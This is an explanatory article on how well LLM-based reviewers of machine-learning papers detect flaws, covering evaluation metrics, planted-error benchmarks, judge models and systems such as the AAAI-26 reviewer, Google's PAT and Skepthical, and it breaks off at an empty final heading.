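# Can LLM reviewers of machine-learning papers catch missing prior work and flawed experiments, and how reliable are their critiques?

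## What is an LLM reviewer, and how can its criticism be tested?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. The leading venues in machine learning are conferences, and four of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Each sends a submission to several reviewers, and more senior researchers, called area chairs, weigh the reviews and recommend acceptance or rejection. The workload has grown fast. The 2026 AAAI conference (AAAI-26) received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at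 Scale*).

Large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in response to written instructions, now do part of this work. An LLM reviewer is an LLM, alone or inside a larger program, that reads a manuscript and writes criticisms of it. Some of this use is official. At AAAI-26, each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. Much of the use is unofficial. For its 2026 conference, ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs as a writing aid if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the text. ICLR (2026) then ran two detection programs over all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both programs had flagged as entirely LLM-written.

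### What reviewers have to judge

The conferences' review forms overlap a good deal. NeurIPS asks about quality, clarity, significance and originality. ICML has nearly the same list, with "soundness" for quality and "presentation" for clarity. Its reviewers rate each from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. Soundness covers whether proofs are correct, experiments are well designed, and results support the claims. ICLR asks four questions about much the same things, including whether the work is well placed in the literature.

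AAAI's instructions cover experiments in the most detail. They include whether the metrics are reasonable, the datasets suit the purpose, others could replicate the evaluation, and the paper includes appropriate baselines (existing methods to compare with the new one).

Reviewers must also judge how much a fault matters. ICML tells them to focus on problems that threaten the main contributions and, when a paper omits earlier work, to consider whether including it would change the conclusions. ICLR does not require authors to compare their method with work published in the two months before the deadline, or with papers that exist only as preprints (posted online without peer review). A reviewer can therefore be right that a paper lacks a comparison even when the omission is not a fault.

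An LLM review looks much like a human one but is usually longer. The AAAI-26 reviews had a title, a brief synopsis, a summary, a list of strengths, a detailed list of weaknesses and a list of references, but no score or recommendation. The weaknesses matter most for testing, and the natural unit to test is the critique, a single claim in the review that the paper has a particular weakness.

### An invented paper and four critiques of it

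Suppose a paper presents LeafSort, a program that sorts photographs of tomato leaves into healthy and diseased. The authors trained it on 9,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000 others, 900 of which show healthy leaves. LeafSort labels 94.0% of the test photographs correctly. Two baselines, a standard image classifier and an older method based on leaf colour, reach 92.5% and 91.0%. The authors conclude that LeafSort detects disease better than existing methods. An appendix contains an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes.

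The paper has four serious flaws:

- The only metric is accuracy, although a program that answered "healthy" every time would score 90.0%.
- The authors took about five photographs of each plant and then divided the photographs at random, so pictures of the same plant ended up in both the training and the test data. This is data leakage: information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates the reported results.
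- They tried fifty settings for LeafSort and ran both baselines with default settings.
- They neither cite nor test a method that other researchers published for the same task two years earlier. Nothing in the manuscript reveals this omission. A reviewer has to remember the earlier method or find it by retrieval, which means fetching other papers by search so that the model reads them instead of relying on memory.

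An LLM reviewer might write these four critiques:

| Critique | Kind |
|---|---|
| "Section 4 reports only accuracy, but 900 of the 1,000 test photographs show healthy leaves, so a constant answer of 'healthy' would score 90.0%. Please report how many of the 100 diseased leaves each method finds." | Correct and specific |
| "The paper contains no ablation, so the source of the gain is unclear." | False |
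| "The evaluation is somewhat limited. Experiments on more datasets would strengthen the paper." | Generic |
| "The caption of Figure 2 has 'acuracy' for 'accuracy'." | Trivial |

The remark about the ablation is a false claim of absence, meaning it says the paper lacks something it contains. An author can refute it by pointing to the appendix. The request for more datasets is harder to answer because it is hardly ever wrong. It is a generic critique, one that could apply to almost any paper in the field. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for LLM reviewers, builds this distinction into its scoring by giving a supporting reason 0 if it is vague, 1 if it refers to the manuscript itself and 2 if it refers to the wider literature. The spelling mistake is real, but correcting it would not change any of the paper's conclusions.

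### Detection rate and precision

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of known flaws that a reviewer reports. Precision is the share of a reviewer's critiques that are correct. The review of LeafSort reports one of the four flaws, so its detection rate is 25%. Its precision depends on what "correct" means. It is 75% if any true statement counts, because only the remark about the ablation is false, but 25% if a critique must identify a weakness that matters.

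A reviewer can have high precision and a low detection rate, or the reverse. If a review makes only the critique about accuracy, its precision is 100% and its detection rate is 25%. If a review makes 20 critiques that include all four flaws and 16 mistakes, its detection rate is 100% and its precision is 20%. An extra critique can never lower the detection rate, so a test that reports only that rate rewards long reviews.

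*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) found the same trade-off. It tested models from the spring of 2025 by having them list up to five critical problems in each of 245 papers whose authors had withdrawn them over an error. OpenAI's o3 listed an average of 4.8 problems per paper and found the admitted error in 48.2% of papers, with an estimated precision of 29.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed 3.3 and found the error in 39.2%, with an estimated precision of 35.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 64.9% of papers and found the admitted error in only 11.0%. It had the highest estimated precision, 36.4%, averaged over the papers where it reported any problems.

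Instead of precision, some studies report a false-positive rate, the share of a reviewer's flags that are judged false. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) counts only clearly false flags and puts doubtful ones in a separate class, so its false-positive rate and precision need not add up to 100%. If a reviewer raises 20 flags, of which 13 are confirmed, 5 are doubtful and 2 are clearly false, its false-positive rate is 10% and its precision is 65%. A reviewer with a low false-positive rate can therefore still raise many critiques that nobody could confirm.

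### Four ways to test a review

Computing any of these numbers requires knowing which errors a paper contains and which critiques are correct. Researchers have four main ways to find this out.

Researchers can test an LLM reviewer by inserting errors into real papers and checking whether it reports them. The record of these planted errors serves as an answer key, and clean copies of the same papers are used to count false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and had an LLM edit the source files to make three altered copies of each paper, usually with four errors per copy. They graded the errors by severity. For example, a subtle numerical error changes the second decimal of a number in the abstract but not in the body, while a blatant one changes 14 galaxies to 140. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had LLMs rewrite passages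 of papers accepted at ICML 2025 to invalidate a central claim. They chose accepted papers because, if a manuscript already had a serious flaw, a model that reported that flaw but missed the planted one could be marked down for a good critique.

Planted errors may differ from the ones authors make. The 2026 audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* used numbers that conflict with a table, reversed conclusions, and descriptions that contradict a figure. Each edit makes one part of the paper inconsistent with another. The data leakage in LeafSort creates no such inconsistency, because the authors describe a random split, they carried one out, and every number in the paper agrees with it. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may not match the natural distribution, and they leave out inadequate experiments and missing controls, which is where LeafSort fails.

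Some planted errors are also hardly worth reporting. Biswas and colleagues had two people inspect 35 of the errors planted for their benchmark. Both judged 22 to be valid errors that a review should raise and 9 to be too minor, and they disagreed on the other 4. Skipping a minor error lowers a reviewer's detection rate, even though the reviewer was arguably right to skip it.

An easier test counts the points that the LLM review shares with human reviews of the same paper. It works on any paper with public reviews and doesn't require inserting flaws. But human reviews often miss important issues and sometimes contain mistakes, which motivated the benchmark *CoCoReviewBench*. Phan and colleagues also cite a NeurIPS experiment suggesting that up to 23% of acceptance decisions may depend on which reviewers a paper gets. An LLM reviewer would get no credit for finding the leakage in LeafSort if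 no human had noticed it, but would get credit for repeating a human's mistake.

Phan and colleagues try to fix this by pooling the flaws that human and LLM reviewers report, discarding the invalid ones, and using the rest as the reference list. They do this because nobody can observe the true number of flaws in a paper. The resulting list is better, but it still omits any flaw that every reviewer missed. If nobody had noticed the leakage, the list for LeafSort would contain at most three serious flaws, and a review that found those three would score 100%.

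Subject experts or a paper's own authors, who know best what is in the appendix, can judge critiques directly, without a reference list. But experts disagree even about a flaw they are shown, as the split verdicts on the AAAI errors show, and authors have a stake in the outcome. Careful judging also takes a lot of labour, and studies often use less thorough methods. The AAAI-26 survey, for instance, asked authors and committee members how far they agreed with statements about a whole review, such as that it made technical errors, so the answers don't identify which critique was wrong. Raters may also respond to the wrong qualities. Xi and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Goldberg and colleagues (2025) that found, among other biases, more attention to style than to substance.

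The remaining approach uses papers whose authors later admitted an error. These errors occurred naturally, and the people best placed to know have confirmed them. Zhang and Abernethy started from 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv for critical errors. Many withdrawal notes were too vague to use, mentioning only "some mistakes". An LLM selected 2,190 papers whose notes appeared to specify the error. The researchers then manually removed duplicates, wrongly screened papers and papers with errors that no reader could detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code, leaving 1,225.

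Even a clear withdrawal note gives only the error that led to the withdrawal. The paper may well contain others, and a reviewer gets no credit for finding them. The results are also more relevant to catching faulty proofs than weak baselines, because about half of the 245 papers in the test set were in mathematics and only 15% were in computer science.

### Judge models

Each of these tests requires thousands of decisions, too many for people to make by hand, so researchers give most of them to a judge model, an LLM that decides whether a review contains a given critique or whether a critique is correct. Checking whether a review mentions a planted error is much easier, because the judge can compare the review with a written record of the error. To decide whether an unexpected critique is correct, the judge has to understand the paper and has no answer key to check against.

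Zubeldia and colleagues used panels of three judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The votes of any two judges correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 on whether a review had detected a planted error, where 1 would mean identical votes. On whether a general criticism of a clean copy was false, they correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. Detection rates are therefore more reliable than false-positive rates, even within the same study.

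Judges also differ in leniency. Zhang and Abernethy used o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted a hit only if both agreed, and found that Gemini was consistently more lenient. In one case, a model had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the withdrawal note mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini judged it "extremely likely" that the two errors were the same. A judge may also favour reviews written by models from its own company. Zubeldia and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with those of the other two on the same reviews and found no such preference. Their test could not detect a bias shared by all three judges, such as a preference for a certain prose style.

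The usual check on a judge model is to have people repeat a sample of its decisions. Biswas and colleagues had two reviewers examine 40 verdicts on whether a review had caught a planted error, and both accepted all but one. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, one of the researchers checked a single astrophysics paper without seeing the verdicts from the panel of judges, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so its detection rate was slightly higher, at 34.8% compared with the researcher's 31.1%. Nobody checked the panel's verdicts on false positives this way, although the judges agreed least on those.

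## How does a reviewing system turn a manuscript into a review?

The simplest LLM reviewer is a model that is given a paper and asked to review it. The team behind the AAAI-26 reviews found that this did not give good results, so it wrote a program that sends the model a series of narrower requests and assembles the answers. Other developers have made different choices about what the model reads, which tools it has and what decides when it uses them. Even with a capable model, these choices limit which flaws a review can report.

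### The AAAI-26 system

According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the program receives only the submitted anonymous PDF. It first converts every image in the PDF to 250 dots per inch. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5, can handle 400,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) at a time, and high-resolution images could exceed that limit.

A separate program, olmOCR, then turns the PDF into Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and tables. Biswas and colleagues added this step because GPT-5 misread equations and tables in early tests when it had only the PDF, and the mistakes ended up in the reviews. The Markdown version writes each equation in LaTeX, a typesetting code, and keeps the layout of tables. GPT-5 gets both versions at every later step, along with instructions for using them together.

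Five stages of review follow, each with its own prompt:

| Stage | What GPT-5 examines | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, the main contribution, and whether the evidence supports it | None |
| Presentation | Clarity, organisation and readability | None |
| Evaluations | Baselines, datasets, metrics, statistical evidence and reproducibility | Python interpreter |
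| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python interpreter |
| Significance | Closely related published work, novelty and missing comparisons | Web search |

At each stage, GPT-5 also receives the prompts and results from earlier stages. Biswas and colleagues published only summaries of the prompts, to make it harder for authors to tailor papers to them or hide instructions to the model in their manuscripts.

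In the invented LeafSort paper, the evaluations stage could catch the reliance on accuracy and the untuned baselines, because its prompt covers metrics and baselines. The summary of that prompt includes nothing about splitting data into training and test sets, so GPT-5 might or might not question the random split of the photographs.

In the significance stage, GPT-5 looks for prior work such as the earlier method that the LeafSort manuscript fails to cite. It searches by keyword in several rounds, using the results of one round to plan the next. It needs the search because its training data end on September 30, 2024, about ten months before reviewing for AAAI-26 began. But the prompt restricts it to work published at leading venues and tells it to ignore preprints, so the review should leave out the earlier method if it existed only as a preprint. The search also comes last, so GPT-5 judges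 the baselines in the evaluations stage before it has looked for better ones.

GPT-5 next combines the findings into a draft review. In a self-critique step, it checks the draft against the paper and flags unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations, then writes a final version that addresses them. When Biswas and colleagues tested the system on planted errors, however, the final review omitted some that the significance stage had caught.

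A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked the finished reviews for offensive or biased language, clues to the authors' identities, missing sections, and signs that a paper raised ethical concerns or broke conference rules. The team then read every review it had flagged. But o4-mini did not have the papers, so it could not check whether a criticism was true. The only accuracy check applied to every review was GPT-5's critique of its own draft, and a model that misread a table while drafting may well misread it again.

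The team ran a sample of 100 reviews, containing 1,356 citations, through GPTZero, a commercial detection service, which flagged ten citations. All ten cited works exist, although one review gave the wrong venue. This rules out widespread invention of papers, but a review can still cite a real paper that is irrelevant to its point.

The run covered 22,977 papers in less than 24 hours. Each paper needed at least eight requests to GPT-5, five for the stages and three for the draft, critique and revision, which makes at least 183,000 requests in all. Before the full run, the team ran the five stages on 30% of the papers and inspected the results by hand. A few papers with unusual graphics formats had to be converted manually and run again. The cost was under $1 per paper, or less than $23,000 in total, and OpenAI donated the credits.

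The Python interpreter runs only code that GPT-5 writes. It can recompute a percentage or test an equation with sample values, but it cannot rerun LeafSort, because the PDF contains neither the program nor the photographs. If a bug in the authors' code had inflated the 94.0%, no stage could detect it. Nor could any stage have detected the fifty settings if the paper had not mentioned them. Supplying the code would require changing more than the prompt. For the 2027 conference, AAAI accepts code and data as a separate archive, due three days after the paper, and does not require reviewers to look at it. The other systems described below also review the manuscript without the authors' code.

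### One prompt, one answer

For comparison, Biswas and colleagues also had GPT-5 review papers with a single prompt and no intermediate stages. Zubeldia and colleagues tested one such prompt that was a single sentence asking for a referee report and another that was 978 lines long. With either prompt, the model reads the paper once and writes its review.

A model given a single prompt can in principle catch any flaw visible in the manuscript, including three of LeafSort's four. Without tools, it has to do arithmetic and algebra by reasoning alone. It also has to rely on its training for the literature, so it cannot identify baselines published after its cutoff date.

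Checking difficult mathematics also takes many reasoning tokens, possibly more than one call allows, as Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. GPT-5, for example, can generate at most 128,000 tokens per call, including its reasoning. The AAAI-26 system avoids this limit by giving each stage its own call.

Running the same prompt many times does not solve the problem either. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists 10 possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time. Ten runs produce about 100 possible problems, of which on average one is the critical error, and someone has to read them all to find it. If the runs are independent, there is a 35% chance that none of them finds it. All ten runs may also concentrate on the same pages.

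OpenReviewer-8B also answers in one pass, but its developers changed the model instead of the prompt. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) collected 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS from 2022 onwards and kept about 79,000, chiefly those whose writers had reported high confidence. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, by training it further on these examples so that it would produce similar reviews. The user supplies a PDF, a program converts it to Markdown, and the model fills in a conference's review form.

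Fine-tuning made OpenReviewer-8B as strict as human reviewers on average. Its mean recommendation on 400 test papers was 5.4 out of 10, the same as the human mean, while OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 7.7. But Idahl and Ahmadi measured how closely the model's reviews resembled human ones, and they acknowledge that a closer resemblance may not mean a better review. A model can learn how severe reviewers are and which complaints they usually make without learning to check a paper. When Zubeldia and colleagues later tested OpenReviewer-8B on planted errors, it found almost none.

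Idahl and Ahmadi removed the appendices from the training papers, although the human reviewers could have read them, so some of the training reviews probably discuss material that the model never received. This prepares the model poorly for judging whether LeafSort, whose ablation is in an appendix, contains an ablation. The model also receives only extracted text, so it cannot detect a flaw that appears only in a plot, and it cannot look up newer papers or run calculations.

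### Dividing the paper instead of the questions

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) also splits the work into many calls, but divides it by part of the paper. A "segmenter" agent groups the pages into segments by theme, such as theory or experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive, so a theorem on page 4 can be grouped with its proof on page 20. The segmenter also gives each segment a computing budget, which is larger for dense or difficult material.

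Review agents, most of them based on Google's Gemini Deep Think, then examine one segment each. They also have the full paper, so they can notice when a claim in the introduction conflicts with a table in their segment. Finally, a synthesis agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to look for hallucinations, such as nonexistent papers or theorems.

Google built the first version of its AI paper assistant for the Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC), a theoretical computer science conference, and it checked only for errors in proofs. The version for ICML 2026 also covers experimental design, confounding factors and missing comparisons. According to Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, it ran in January 2026 on about 4,500 papers and took around 30 minutes for each. Only the authors saw the feedback,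 which they received before submitting. Very large PDFs sometimes made the models fail.

PAT's design suits long proofs and errors deep in a paper, but it is less suited to finding omitted literature. In the published design, search runs at the end to check what the review agents have written. This check can remove a reference that an agent invented, but a complaint that LeafSort ignores an earlier method would have to start from the model's existing knowledge.

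The two pilots had some of the same weaknesses that the AAAI team had worked around. Authors reported wrong dates and outdated knowledge, misread PDFs, and claims that a correct proof was wrong. Jayaram and colleagues addressed the first two problems with better search and PDF conversion. They are still working on the false claims about proofs, which they attribute to reasoning failures that affect any LLM-based system.

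### Offering a tool and enforcing its use

The AAAI-26 program requires GPT-5 to complete all five stages, but using the Python interpreter is optional. In the evaluations and correctness stages, GPT-5 is prompted to use the interpreter if needed, so GPT-5 can finish either stage without running any code.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves far more decisions to the model. An LLM chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Zubeldia and colleagues set it up as a reviewer with Claude Opus 4.7. It could read files, write and run Python, use the Wolfram computer algebra engine and fetch papers from arXiv. In principle, this allows a wider range of checks than any other design here. For example, it could test LeafSort's numbers in ways that nobody had programmed, or look for the missing method among recent preprints.

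Claude Code's behavior depended on the prompt. With the one-sentence request, it read the PDF and wrote its review without running any scripts. With the 978-line instructions, it took a median of nine turns and wrote 21 Python scripts across the 60 manuscripts in the astrophysics part of the test. It never used the Wolfram engine, although the instructions encouraged it to, and it never retrieved a cited paper.

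Zubeldia and colleagues built their own reviewer, Skepthical, so that the checks do not depend on such a choice. Ordinary program code starts each check and passes the result to a model. The system has four modules, which run in parallel:

- **Citations.** A model picks the most important claims that rest on a cited source, one for every 10,000 characters of the paper and at most ten. The program finds each source on arXiv and downloads it. Another model then reads the source and judges whether it supports the claim, with instructions to ignore anything it may already know about the work. A second pass adds up to three claims that look suspicious.
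- **Mathematics.** One model extracts the central equations and prepares code to test them. A model from a different company checks that the code matches the paper and that standard equations have their usual form. The Wolfram engine then tests whether the two sides of an equation agree, and a further program checks the units.
- **Numerics.** Two models from different companies separately list numerical statements, each with a quotation from the paper. The program keeps only the statements that both have found, and a third model rereads the quoted passage without being told the number. Python code then does the arithmetic, for example adding up a column and comparing it with the printed total.
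- **General issues.** Two models work through the same checklist and a third merges their reports. A fourth reads the paper without a checklist.

The system takes about 24 minutes to process a typical 12-page astrophysics paper. The precautions in its numerics module guard against a common source of false criticism, in which a model misreads a number and then criticizes the paper for the resulting error. Because of these precautions, the code does not check numerical statements that only one of the two models notices, although another model reads the whole paper for errors that the others missed.

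The forced checks cover only certain kinds of error. LeafSort's numbers are consistent, so the mathematics and numerics modules would find no errors. The citation module retrieves only cited papers that are on arXiv, so it would never download the paper on the missing method. Skepthical would have to find all four of LeafSort's flaws in the general-issues module, where models read and reason much as they do with a single prompt.

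Enforcing checks can help a system catch far more of the errors they target. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught many more planted citation errors than Claude Code did with the same written instructions. It had no such lead in the machine-learning papers, probably because the models had learned more of that literature in training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because Skepthical uses models from three companies and Claude Code used one. However, Claude Code's improvised scripts found more of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics than Skepthical's fixed checks did.

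### Searching arXiv first

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free website for authors, always searches the literature as part of its process. Its code is not public, but Jiang and Ng describe the workflow in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. The program converts the PDF to Markdown, and an LLM writes search queries of varying breadth. Some are for benchmarks and baselines, some for other papers on the same problem, and some for related techniques. A search service then runs the queries on arXiv.

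The program downloads the titles, authors and abstracts of the results, and the LLM selects the most relevant papers. For each one, it either uses the abstract or requests a summary of the full text focused on particular points. It then writes the review from the manuscript and the collected summaries, following a template. If the author names ICLR as the target venue, the site also calculates a score out of 10 from ratings on seven dimensions, including originality and the soundness of the experiments.

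This design can catch omitted work that is newer than the model's training data, which a single prompt cannot. It misses nearly the opposite kind of work from the AAAI-26 system. The search covers arXiv, so it would not find LeafSort's missing predecessor if that paper appeared only in an agricultural journal. Jiang and Ng expect less accurate reviews in fields where little research is posted on arXiv. The search will also return unpublished preprints, so the reviewer may fault a paper for omitting comparisons that ICLR does not require. Because the first selection relies on abstracts, it could drop a paper that tests the same task but does not mention it in the abstract.

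The published workflow has no step for running code. The reviewer also reads only the first 15 pages of a PDF, according to Zubeldia and colleagues, who cut the manuscripts to the same length for OpenReviewer-8B. Many machine-learning papers put proofs, training details and ablations in appendices beyond that point. If LeafSort's ablation were on page 16, the reviewer could not find a mistake in it and might wrongly report that it was never done.

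## How often do LLM reviewers find errors planted in a paper?

In a November 2026 audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, the best LLM reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with almost 6,000 words of instructions, found 81% of the errors planted in recent machine-learning papers. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 64%, and two other leading models found 44% and 11%. Two small models fine-tuned for reviewing or error detection found less than 3%. Tests with other papers and other errors have given very different figures, sometimes for the same model.

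### The November 2026 audit

The 15 machine-learning papers were preprints submitted to arXiv on July 15, 2026. The training data of every model in the audit ended before then, so no model could have seen the papers in training. They covered eight subfields. Their median length was nine pages, and none was longer than 20.

Each paper had three altered copies, and each copy contained one citation error, one numerical error, one mathematical error and one general error, such as a contradiction between sections. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. This made 12 errors per paper and 180 in all. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the edits. A program accepted an edit only if the original passage occurred exactly once in the source files, the citations stayed the same and the altered paper still compiled.

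The published examples come from the astrophysics half of the audit, which used the same catalogue of errors as the machine-learning half, with one exception. A blatant mathematical error could be a mismatch of physical units in astrophysics, but was a mismatch of array shapes in machine learning, where equations often have no units.

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A cited figure of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | A cited result loses the condition under which it holds | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
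| Numbers | A constant is 370 in one section and 360 elsewhere | A 200-fold speedup cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes (it should be 4) | 40% of cases are inadmissible and the remaining 75% are acceptable |
| Mathematics | A coefficient of 2 becomes 4 | A product replaces a sum | A formula without units gains a term measured in solar masses |
| General issues | "Affect" replaces "effect" | One passage calls a phase "contracting" and the others call it "expanding" | The abstract reports that costs grow steeply, and the body reports that they grow only mildly |

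Three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, voted on whether each review had reported each error. When they disagreed or had low confidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the case again using the full PDF. These rechecks reversed 2.7% of the verdicts.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested eleven of their twelve systems on the machine-learning papers. They tested the twelfth, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, only on astrophysics papers, where it found 40.7% of the errors. The table gives the machine-learning results as percentages. The last column also includes citation errors, which most systems found less often than other types of error.

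| Reviewer | Instructions | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues | All 180 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 80.0 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 91.1 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 55.6 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 84.4 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 4.4 | 11.1 | 28.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 57.8 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 51.1 |
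| Claude Code | One sentence | 42.2 | 24.4 | 55.6 | 34.4 |
| Claude Code | Long | 86.7 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| Skepthical | Built in | 91.1 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 76.7 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Built in | 2.2 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | Built in | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

With only 15 papers, the totals for the stronger systems are uncertain by about five to nine percentage points either way. The gap between GPT-5.5 with long instructions and Skepthical could therefore be due to chance, but the gaps between the three models with the one-sentence prompt are far too large for that. Of those three, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the fewest errors, even though it had written the errors itself.

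Tools made little difference on the machine-learning papers. With the long instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 72.2% of the planted errors in a single call and 73.3% inside Claude Code, where it could run Python. In astrophysics, the same change raised detection by 12 points for numerical errors and 16 for mathematical ones. The astrophysics papers had a median of 12 displayed equations, against 5 in the machine-learning papers, so there was more for a script to check. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper in the astrophysics runs, while a single call with long instructions averaged $0.55. On machine-learning papers, the extra spending produced no measurable gain over the best single call.

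The two small models did badly even in the field they were trained on. OpenReviewer-8B found 3 of the 180 errors, and the PaperAudit-Bench detector found 5. Both missed more than 95% of the blatant errors.

### What the prompt changed

The one-sentence prompt did not mention checking sums or equations. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 found 36 of the 45 numerical errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2. Gemini found 26 with the long instructions, so it could evidently detect many errors that it did not look for, or did not mention, with the one-sentence prompt.

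The long prompt might have helped by naming the kinds of error to look for or by explaining how to look for them. To find out which mattered, Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a 471-word version that named the four types and gave a brief example of each. This version raised total detection to 76.1% for GPT-5.5, 65.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, 48.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66.7% for Claude Code. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the model what to check.

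The remaining 5,500 words of the full instructions improved the detection of citation errors and general issues, but the three models found fewer mathematical errors on average. Gemini found 80.0% of the mathematical errors with the short list and 62.2% with the full instructions. A long checklist may spread a model's effort over too many tasks. Both sets of detailed instructions also raised the false-positive rate on the clean machine-learning papers, at least for the three models working in a single call.

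Researchers had seen the same effect with much weaker models. As Xi and colleagues recount, Liu and Shah (2023) planted errors in 13 short papers. GPT-4 struggled to find them when asked for a review and did better when asked specifically for errors. A conference reviewer who pastes in a paper and asks for a review may get much worse checking than the same model could provide if asked to look for errors.

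Studies that ask the LLM for a list of errors are not comparable with studies that check whether a complete review mentions the error. Zhang and Abernethy's withdrawn-paper test and *FLAWS* asked for a list, while the AAAI-26 team and Sakana AI judged complete reviews.

### Which errors the reviewers missed

Severity affected detection less than one might expect. Across the nine capable systems, detection of numerical errors rose from 57.0% for subtle ones to 71.1% for blatant ones, and detection of mathematical errors rose from 54.8% to 64.4%. For general issues, detection fell from 71.1% for subtle errors to 45.2% for clear ones, then rose to 80.7% for blatant ones.

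The dip occurs because the subtle general errors were typos, repeated words and small slips in notation, which a language model spots easily. The clear ones included methods that contradicted the results and claims about evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper. Those are closer to what a conference wants its reviewers to notice, and the systems missed more than half of them. A single rate for "general issues" hides this difference because it counts a typo the same as a contradiction.

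The systems also missed different errors. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code with long instructions found 91%, but whether one found an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. If their misses were independent, the two together would find about 98%. An editor who ran both would also get the false alarms of both.

Each altered copy contained four errors, and Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that a blatant error distracted reviewers from a subtle one. Reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The researchers could not test whether reviewers do better or worse when a paper contains only one error, because that would have required four times as many altered copies.

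### The AAAI-26 system against a single prompt

Biswas and colleagues, the team behind the AAAI-26 reviews, built their own test, SPECS, around the five stages of their system. They took papers from the AAAI 2025 proceedings and found their source files on arXiv. An LLM then edited the files to introduce errors, each violating one of the five criteria. After discarding edits that did not match the source or that stopped the paper from compiling, the team had 783 altered papers.

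GPT-5 reviewed each altered paper twice, once with a single prompt and once through the full AAAI-26 system. A judge model then decided whether each review identified the specific error. The single prompt found 336 errors (42.9%) and the full system found 500 (63.9%). The table also gives the detection rate for the one stage designed to catch each kind of error.

| Criterion | Altered papers | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
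|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The full system did better on every criterion, and each gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each stage was better than the other four at catching its own kind of error, which supports splitting the review into separate requests. For most criteria, the final review also did better than the matching stage alone, because other stages had caught some of the same errors.

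Significance was the exception. That stage found 82 of the 154 errors, but the final review reported only 69, so it left out at least 13 errors that GPT-5 had found. The self-critique step may be partly responsible, because it checks the draft only against the paper, and a complaint about a paper's place in the literature often depends on other sources. The drafting step may also have left errors out when it combined five sets of findings. In either case, better searching alone would not fix the problem.

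SPECS supports the claim that the full system finds more errors, but not that its reviews are better overall. The test did not include clean copies, so it cannot show how many false criticisms came with the extra detections. The full system also makes more requests to GPT-5, which gives it more chances to mention any given flaw. However, the 64% figure may understate how often the system reports errors that matter, because human checkers judged some of the planted errors too minor to raise.

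### Earlier tests

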